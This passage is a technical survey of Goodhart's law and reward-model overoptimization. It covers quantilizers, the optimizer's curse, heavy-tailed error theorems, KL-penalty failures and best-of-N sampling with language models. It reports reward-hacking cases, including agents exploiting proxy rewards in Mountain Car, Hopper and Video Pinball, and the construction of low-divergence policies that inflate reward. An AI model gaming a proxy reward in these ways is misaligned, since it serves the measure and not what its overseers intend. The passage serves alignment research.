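The error bound uses the mean size of the errors. Carey studied what happens if an engineer knows only the mean of e itself, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. A quantilizer still gives the best guarantee if the model never underestimates an option's value, or underestimates it by at most a known amount. If underestimates can be arbitrarily large but overestimates can't, either maximization or imitation of the reference distribution gives the best guarantee. If both can be arbitrarily large, only imitation gives any guarantee.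 This is because very harmful and very beneficial options may balance out in the reference distribution, and a quantilizer could make the harmful ones up to 1/q times as likely while dropping the beneficial ones.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differed from the true reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. The optimizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
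- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The optimizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimizer trapped the ball.

The quantilizers, which learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, earned more true reward than the optimizer on all three tasks. But only the q = 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory suggests a different pattern, since Video Pinball was the only task that met its conditions. Carey notes that the theorems assume exact draws from the top of the reference distribution, while the trained systems only approximated them from a limited number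 of demonstrations.

### Trading accuracy against optimization pressure

The bounds for uniform error and for mean absolute error are the two ends of a family. For any optimizer, let w(x) = π(x)/p(x) be the density ratio, or how many times likelier x is under the optimizer's choice than under the reference distribution. The expected size of the error at the chosen option is the reference average of w·|e|. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, splits this into two factors:

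expected |e| ≤ (mean of |e|^r)^(1/r) × (mean of w^s)^(1/s), where 1/r + 1/s = 1

Both means are over the reference distribution. The first factor measures the model's accuracy and the second measures optimization pressure. Raising r puts more weight on the largest errors, which makes the accuracy requirement stricter, but it also lowers s, which gives the optimizer more freedom.

Three values of r give familiar measures of error. As r goes to infinity, the first factor becomes ε, the largest error, and the second becomes the mean of w, which is always 1, so there is no need to limit the optimizer. At r = 2, the first factor is the root mean squared error and the second is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the mean of (w − 1)². At r = 1, the first factor is the mean absolute error and the second is the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer caps at 1/q.

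The last two columns of this table apply the bounds to a quantilizer with q = 1%, for which χ² is 99. One column is for the million designs and the other is for a model that is off by 0.1 on every option.

| Known accuracy | Required limit on the optimizer | Bound on expected error | One error of 1.1 in a million | Error of 0.1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform error bound, ε | None | ε | 1.1 | 0.1 |
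| Mean squared error, MSE | Chi-squared divergence | √(MSE·(1 + χ²)) | 0.011 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error, MAE | Largest density ratio, M | M·MAE | 0.00011 | 10 |

All three bounds hold at once, so an engineer who knows all three measures of error can use the smallest bound. A cap on the density ratio works best against large, rare errors and is poorly suited to a small error on every option, for which the uniform bound is 100 times tighter.

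The middle row matters in practice because engineers often train and test models by mean squared error, and Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared limit for language models. KL divergence is a more common measure of optimization pressure, but limiting it gives a comparable bound only if errors become rare fast enough as their size increases.

These bounds cover the error at the chosen option. To bound regret, the firm also has to limit how much the model underrates the comparison option. The same inequality gives that limit if the reference distribution assigns the comparison option enough probability.

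### Stopping early

Quantilizing is a form of *soft optimization*, which means deliberately searching less hard than one could. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general argument for it, based on how many bits of information a proxy reward carries about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent stays close enough to a suitable starting distribution over policies. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so an engineer would still have to find it and decide how close the agent must stay.

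In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues study another limit, optimizing the proxy step by step and stopping before the true reward can fall. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later time steps counting less. A policy's total reward is found by multiplying each of these frequencies by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces.

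An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward while the proxy still rises. Each additional face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so more optimization increases the risk.

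The stopping rule assumes that the engineer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the true reward could be falling only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. The engineer can detect this from the proxy alone, because the proxy's rate of increase is proportional to cos φ. The engineer stops when this rate drops below sin θ times its maximum, which is the rate along the proxy's own direction. With θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate.

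Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision processes, with a range of proxies at known angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The loss was smaller when θ was small. About four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent, so the rule often gave up reward without any benefit. If the engineer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule, while setting it too high only makes the rule stop sooner.

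In the million-design example, the angle between the model and the truth is about 0.2 degrees, but fully optimizing the model gives a regret of 1. An optimizer that starts with equal probabilities and uses the correct angle stops with its probability spread over roughly the top 2.4% of designs, weighted toward the highest scores. Its expected regret is about 0.009. The best stopping point on the same path would give about 0.006, but finding it requires knowing where the error is.

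The main difficulty is estimating θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest doing this from the way the proxy was learned and the amount of training data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. But θ depends on rewards across all states and actions, including those that people rarely reach. A proxy can match the true reward closely in ordinary behaviour and still be at a wide angle to it, so a low average error there doesn't show that θ is small.

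## Choosing among noisy estimates: the optimizer's curse and heavy-tailed errors

The model in the million-design example was exact for every design but one. More often, every estimate is somewhat wrong, and nobody knows in which direction. Suppose the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that the errors for any one option would average to zero over many repeated estimates. The highest estimate will still be too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

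Their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. Since the option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

The bias comes from the choice, because a positive error makes an option more likely to win. The winner looks worse than it is only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. With more options, the highest error is larger:

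| Number of equal options | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment (standard deviations) | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. For n options, it is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations.

The regret in all these cases is zero, since the options are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that raw estimates can keep regret low even among unequal options, because they use all the data to find the winner. Holding back some data for a fresh, unbiased estimate of the winner reduces disappointment but leaves less data for the choice.

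### When the options differ

Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart. The disappointment figures in their 2006 paper were too low because of a mistake in a simulation, and their *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) gives the right ones. The last column below is calculated from the same set-up. All values are in standard deviations of the estimates.

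| Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the options' true values move apart, because the best option is increasingly likely to be chosen even without a lucky error. Regret first rises and then falls, because mistakes are common but lose little when the options are close, and as the gap widens each mistake loses more but eventually becomes rare.

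### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the true values were likely to be before anyone made the estimates. If the prior is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and the errors are normal with variance σ², the best guess at an option's true value is

μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − μ)

This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, pulls every estimate toward the mean. Suppose the firm has 1,000 bridge designs whose true failure loads average 80 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 10. The simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of 10, so the formula keeps half of each design's distance from the mean. The highest simulated load will be about 126 tonnes, which shrinks to 103. The chosen design's true failure load is also 103 tonnes on average, so without shrinkage the firm would overestimate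 it by an average of 23 tonnes.

Shrunken estimates avoid the optimizer's curse because each one is the average true value given the full set of raw estimates. The choice depends only on those raw estimates, so it can't bias an average that already takes them into account. The raw estimates are unbiased in a different sense, since they are right on average for a given true value. This difference answers a reader of the online post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who objected that shrinkage only produces a new set of estimates, which might suffer from the same problem.

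Shrinkage doesn't make the firm's bridge stronger, though. It shrinks all the estimates by the same proportion, so their order stays the same and the firm picks the same design. The strongest of the 1,000 designs carries about 112 tonnes on average, and the firm's regret is about 9 tonnes with or without the correction.

The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. In an example from another reader of the post, each of ten boxes has a label showing the number of gold coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is labeled 50, and its dice have only one side, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their dice have 20 sides, and their labels run from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50.

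Shrinkage leads to the right choice here. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. Only about 7% of the variation therefore seems to come from real differences between boxes, so the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, slightly below the certain 50.

That calculation estimated the prior from the labels themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. A fuller version, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, also allows for uncertainty about the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper a year later.

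A wrong prior makes the correction inaccurate. If the firm believes its designs vary twice as much as they do, it keeps 80% of each design's distance from the mean instead of half. The winner's estimate then shrinks only to 117 tonnes, and the expected disappointment is still 14 tonnes.

Researchers at Meta face this problem because the company launches the product changes that test best in online experiments. In an early version of their paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. In the full version, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so that the result depends less on a single shared prior. In simulations and on Meta's own data, this reduced bias more than existing methods, even when the model's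 assumptions were substantially wrong.

The formula also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. If they aren't, shrinking every estimate by the same proportion can be badly wrong for the highest estimates, which are the ones an optimizer chooses from.

### Whether harder selection helps

In the firm's example, searching more designs always helps. With a million designs instead of 1,000, the expected disappointment rises from 23 to 34 tonnes, but the chosen design carries 114 tonnes instead of 103, because half of any increase in the winning estimate is a real increase in the load the design can carry. The benefit of searching more depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

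An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t eventually exceeds any exponentially shrinking function of t, such as e^(−t/100). Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. A power law has a heavy tail, such as one where the probability of an error above t falls like 1/t³. With 1,000 equally good options, the expected disappointment is about 14 standard deviations for errors that follow this power law and 3.2 for normal errors. With a million options, it is about 155 for the power law and 4.9 for normal errors.

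*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens to the true value under several kinds of error. The table below applies the paper's approach to options with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In all three columns, the errors are independent of the true values and have a standard deviation of 0.087, so each model's estimates have a correlation of 0.96 with the true values. Each entry is the average true value of the options the optimizer keeps.

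| Options kept, by model value | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top millionth | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The three models are almost equally useful for finding the top tenth. Selecting more strictly than that helps when the errors are normal, makes no difference when they are exponential, and undoes nearly all the gain when they follow a power law.

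If an optimizer keeps only options whose model values exceed a threshold, an option worth 1 can pass with an error 1 smaller than an option worth 0 needs. With power-law errors, the better option is 1,331 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 1.1, but only 8 times as likely at 2 and 1.4 times as likely at 10, because an error above 10 is not much rarer than an error above 9. With exponential errors, the ratio stays at about 100,000 however high the threshold is, and with normal errors it grows without limit as the threshold rises.

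El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which further optimization of the measure is useless, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. In the table, exponential errors lead to the weak law and power-law errors lead to the strong one. Under the strong law, the model and the truth are negatively correlated among the top options. For instance, among options with a model value above 2, the worthless ones have an average model value of 3 and the best ones 2.5. This happens because a worthless option needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot.

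El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for how strictly to select. If the correlation between model and truth is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious in the example above, where its limit is the top 30% but the average true value peaks at about the top 8%.

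An optimizer that knew the shape of the error distribution could avoid the loss. With power-law errors, an option with a model value of 1.1 is worth 0.95 on average, while one with a model value of 2 is worth only 0.71. A Bayesian with the right error model would therefore prefer the option with the lower model value. The shape is hard to learn because ordinary test data contain few extreme errors, and all three models look alike down to the top 10%.

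### When the gain vanishes

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, proved more general results, again for errors that are independent of the true value. As the threshold on the model value rises, the average true value of the options above it behaves in one of two ways:

- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.
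- If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value returns to what it was with no selection at all.

The second result needs a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. A very large sum of two errors must almost always come from one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. The probability that the true value exceeds a high threshold must also be smaller than the probability that the error does, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold. If the true value has the heavier tail, the error's contribution vanishes and selection works well. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a fund with thin-tailed forecasting errors could search without limit and still choose well.

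Thomas and Kwa call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that ending up no better than before isn't usually a catastrophe. They replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a system completely losing one skill while learning another. If the errors are independent of the true values, selection can't push the average true value below where it started. For any fixed error, requiring a high model value means requiring a high true value, which can't lower the average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the post, gives this argument as the answer to an exercise.

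### A small KL divergence doesn't prevent this

Developers often train language models to earn a high score from a reward model, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model (the model before this training). They hope the penalty will keep the answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

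Their proof constructs such a policy by making extremely high rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the base model's answer has a reward above t with probability 1/t³. The new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. Answers with rewards above t have an average reward of 1.5t, so they add about 15 to the overall average, whatever t is.

| Threshold t | Chance of a reward above t, base model | Chance under new policy | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
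|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence is roughly the probability of the rare answers multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has increased. As t rises, the probability falls faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence shrinks. If rewards were exponentially distributed, so that the chance of exceeding t was e^(−t), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any high threshold.

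Kwa and colleagues also show that if the true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps its average close to the base model's. The extra reward is then nearly all error. But the theorem shows only that policies with this kind of extra reward exist, and training might find others. They think that ordinary training with a KL penalty will more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still raise the true value. They expect trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do. A bounded reward prevents the problem but can create another. If a trading program is rewarded for profit and the reward is capped in both directions, the program has no incentive to limit losses beyond the cap.

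The last column of the table suggests another remedy, which is to limit the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it rises as the KL divergence falls. Limiting it would rule out these policies, in line with the bound for mean squared error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a version of chi-squared at order 2. It proves that a limit on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the average reward can rise. The theorem covers heavy tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1, but not power laws. It bounds the reward model's score but doesn't guarantee any true value.

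To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. A larger reward model, which the training never used, stood in for the true reward. With a KL penalty, the larger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they were much more stable, typically rising and then levelling off. The transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so a method that only ranks the answers would have made the same choices without it. The KL-penalized training failed because it responds to the size of the scores as well as their order.

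### The tails of real reward models

Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails artificially because the common open reward models don't seem to have them. Kwa and colleagues had examined two such models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for the random sequences could fit either a light or a heavy tail. They gave more weight to the chatbot's texts because no one would use a random text generator as a base model.

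Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for text with the highest possible reward, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best result was useless for the low-KL trick, because a chatbot that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward for 13 nats of KL divergence.

This is reasonable evidence that these two models have light tails, but it is incomplete. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a better search might find much higher rewards. The measurements also cover the reward rather than its error, and a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed true value, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

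If errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, more optimization should keep increasing it, but Gao and co-authors found that the true reward eventually falls as the KL divergence grows. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Assuming that the model is unbiased at every level of true value is weaker than assuming independence, and Kwa and colleagues show that it isn't enough, even with light tails. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, options with a model value of 20 have an average true value of 4, and harder selection keeps raising that average. Now suppose the model is exact for every option with a true value above 1 or below −1. The errors are smaller than before, but harder selection now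 drives the average true value back toward zero. A model value of 20 requires either a true value of 20 or a mediocre option with an error nearly 10 standard deviations above zero, and the second is far more likely. Selection worked in the independent case only because the model also overrated good options.

When errors depend on true value, selection can also do worse than no selection at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but heavier tails for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, it favours worse and worse options, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

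Majka and El-Mhamdi study two kinds of dependence. In the first, the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the options above it is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that the true value varies more than the error (a > b), which guarantees that a + c is positive. Harder selection then always raises the average true value. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no correlation, two-thirds of the model value is real. A correlation of −0.5 between true value and error raises this to about 81%, because the model then tends to underestimate good options, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to about 61%. Without the assumption, a + c can be negative, and harder selection then lowers the average true value. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by a quarter of a unit for every unit that the threshold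 rises. Such a model would be easy to reject, though, because a + c is the covariance between the model value and the true value, which is negative here even before any selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case *benign*. The correlation between model and truth among the selected options shrinks to zero, yet the true value still goes to its maximum. They also redefine the weak and strong laws by the true value, which stays below its maximum under the weak law and falls to its minimum under the strong one. By this definition, the power-law errors in the earlier table give only a weak law, since the true value returns to 0.5 rather than falling to 0.

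The second case does give a strong law. The true value has an exponential distribution, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors occur mostly on options with low true values. As the threshold rises, the average true value goes to zero, and faster when the error's tail is lighter. A tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the average true value by a factor of 100 if the error's density falls like 1/t³, and by a factor of 10,000 if it falls like 1/t⁵. Lighter tails are therefore not always safer, because it also matters which options have the large errors.

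### The objection about generalization

Critics in online discussions have a more basic objection, that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is approximately right everywhere, the 2ε theorem already shows that optimizing it is safe. In the cases people worry about, the proxy is right under ordinary conditions but unrelated to the goal elsewhere. A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of smiles, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of smiling dummies. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written to manipulate them. The reviewer doubts that such errors behave at all like independent random noise.

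A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows a failure of this kind. A program recommends items to a user over 100 rounds, and the user's stated preference drifts toward whatever the program has already shown. The measure used to compare programs underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 programs, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score. The program with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The highest true score was 56,539.

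The objection is a good reason to distrust the independence assumption, but tails still matter. If an optimizer can only pick from random draws, the reference distribution already includes any region where the model breaks down, perhaps with a tiny probability. Errors there belong to the tail and may well depend on the true value. The theory then applies in principle, but a test on ordinary options will probably miss that part of the tail. If the optimizer can instead build options that the reference distribution never produces, the distribution's tails don't limit the errors on those options.

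Thomas and Kwa largely accept this. One of them replied to a reader that they had set out to study only regressional Goodhart, the loss that comes from noise in the proxy, and that failures outside the proxy's normal range are probably more important overall.

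## Best-of-N sampling with a learned reward model

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimize a language model's answers. A program samples N answers to the same question, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model doesn't change, so the reference distribution is the distribution of its ordinary answers.

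Best-of-N sampling can compete with more elaborate methods. OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing the web, beat answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning. Even choosing the best of four made a clear difference to human judges.

N sets the optimization pressure. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, and the KL divergence from the base model is ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. This grows slowly, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per question. When OpenAI's systems were trained with reinforcement learning, the true objective typically began to fall at about 10 nats.

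### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes with optimization. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

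Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-N, the gold score, measured from the base model's average, closely followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d², the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak is at 2 nats, which corresponds to N = 19, then the best of about 8,100 answers is no better than a single draw. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

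Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d), and took far more KL divergence to reach its peak and to fall from it than under best-of-N sampling. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods.

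One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model is an imperfect judge too, and the experiment doesn't measure how far it differs from people.

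Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

### Coverage and the two-term bound

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with two quantities, the reward model's error and the base model's coverage. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers to a given question, so ε here is a root mean squared error, not a uniform error bound.

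*Coverage* describes how well the base model's answers represent good ones. Huang and colleagues measure it against a comparator, a policy with a high true reward. For each answer, they divide its probability under the comparator by its probability under the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the average of this ratio over answers sampled from the comparator, so a low C means good coverage. Suppose the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the comparator gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the comparator as under the base model, so C = 20.

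A stricter measure, uniform coverage, uses the largest density ratio instead of the average. Both measures equal 20 in this example, but they can differ greatly. Suppose a comparator is nearly identical to the base model, but gives one excellent answer with probability 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. Its largest density ratio is 1,000, while C is about 2.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N satisfies

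regret ≲ C·ln(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

once N is large enough compared with C·ln(1/ε). The sign ≲ means that the bound leaves out constant factors. The coverage term, C·ln(1/ε)/N, falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The error term, √(N·ε²), grows with N because the search reaches rarer answers, where the reward model can be much further off. It follows from the same inequality that limited a quantilizer's expected error, since the reference mean of the squared density ratio is at most N for best-of-N.

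The table shows both terms for ε = 0.01 and C = 2, with the constant factors set to 1.

| N | Coverage term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an error of 0.01, the error term covers the whole range of rewards at N = 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. The sum is lowest at about N = 150. The best N grows roughly like (C/ε)^(2/3), but developers can rarely calculate this N because they don't know C or ε for an individual question.

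### What no choice of N can fix

The error term reflects a loss that can actually occur. Suppose that ordinary answers are all worth 1, and that a fraction 1/N of answers are worth ε√N less but get a slightly higher score. The mean squared error is then about ε². Best-of-N has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one of these overrated answers, in which case it returns one. With ε = 0.01 and N = 100, 1% of answers are overrated by 0.1. With N = 10,000, one answer in 10,000 is overrated by 1, and the expected regret is 0.63. The worst reward model therefore depends on N, and the regret of a particular reward model may grow more slowly than the error term.

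Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, for every N, best-of-N has a regret of about ε^(2/3) on some problem with good coverage, and even the best choice of N doesn't avoid this in general.

Other methods can do better, but only up to a limit. For any method that sees only the base model's answers, their probabilities and their scores, and for any coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a problem on which its regret is at least

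¼·√(C·ε²)

With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.01. It exists because the same scores are compatible with many different true rewards. The limit shrinks in proportion to ε, while the best guarantee for best-of-N shrinks like ε^(2/3). Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore lower the general limit by a factor of 1,000, but the best-of-N guarantee by a factor of only about 100.

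Best-of-N does much better if uniform coverage is good. If no density ratio exceeds C∞, the coverage term falls exponentially, like e^(−N/C∞), so N can stay small. With about C∞·ln(1/ε) draws, the regret is at most about √(C∞·ε²·ln(1/ε)), which is again nearly proportional to ε. This applies to questions whose answers are either right or wrong, as in the first example above, where both measures of coverage were 20.

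### Inference-time pessimism

*Pessimism* means optimizing a cautious estimate, one that is lower where the model may be wrong. Huang and colleagues apply it to the whole distribution of answers. Their method aims for the distribution that maximizes

expected score − (β/2)·χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base model and β sets the degree of caution. The best distribution has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by a weight, (score − λ)/β, and drops answers that score below the cutoff λ. The program can't compute this distribution exactly, because it can't list every possible answer, so it uses samples:

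1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the weights of these answers, counting dropped answers as 0, average 1. This is the normalization step, which makes the new probabilities add up to about 1.
3. Draw answers from the base model again and consider them one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any answer could have.
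4. Return the first accepted answer. If the program accepts none of the N, it returns one further draw.

Steps 3 and 4 are known as *rejection sampling*. Suppose five equally common answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.65, and only the top two answers keep any weight, 3.5 for the top answer and 1.5 for the runner-up. The program always accepts the top answer when it comes up and accepts the runner-up 43% of the time, so in the long run it returns the top answer 70% of the time and the runner-up 30%. With β = 0.3, the cutoff drops to 0.325 and the top answer's share to 45%. Best-of-N chooses the top answer whenever it is in the sample.

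A larger N makes this procedure more exact, but no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as under the base model, however large N is. A quantilizer has a similar cap but gives equal weight to all the answers it keeps, while this procedure gives more weight to answers with higher scores. With a KL penalty, the weights grow exponentially with the score. At β = 0.1, the largest density ratio could then be about 22,000 instead of about 10, and rejection sampling would need at least that many draws.

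With enough draws, the regret of the pessimistic method is at most about

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The term β·C is the loss from too much caution, and ε²/β is the loss from too little. They are equal when β = ε/√C, where the bound is proportional to √(C·ε²), which is within a constant factor of the limit for all methods. With ε = 0.01 and C = 2, each of the three terms is 0.014, for a total of 0.042, compared with 0.18 for the best choice of N above. This takes on the order of 1,000 draws. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers don't usually know, but any fixed β gives a guarantee that holds however large N becomes. The true reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

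### Results on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math word problems. An answer's true reward is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. They used four small language models and four reward models, with N = 8,192. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for best-of-N and then for pessimism. The reward models get larger from left to right.

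| Language model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 / +0.3 | +1.2 / +1.3 | +5.7 / +5.4 | +5.9 / +4.8 |
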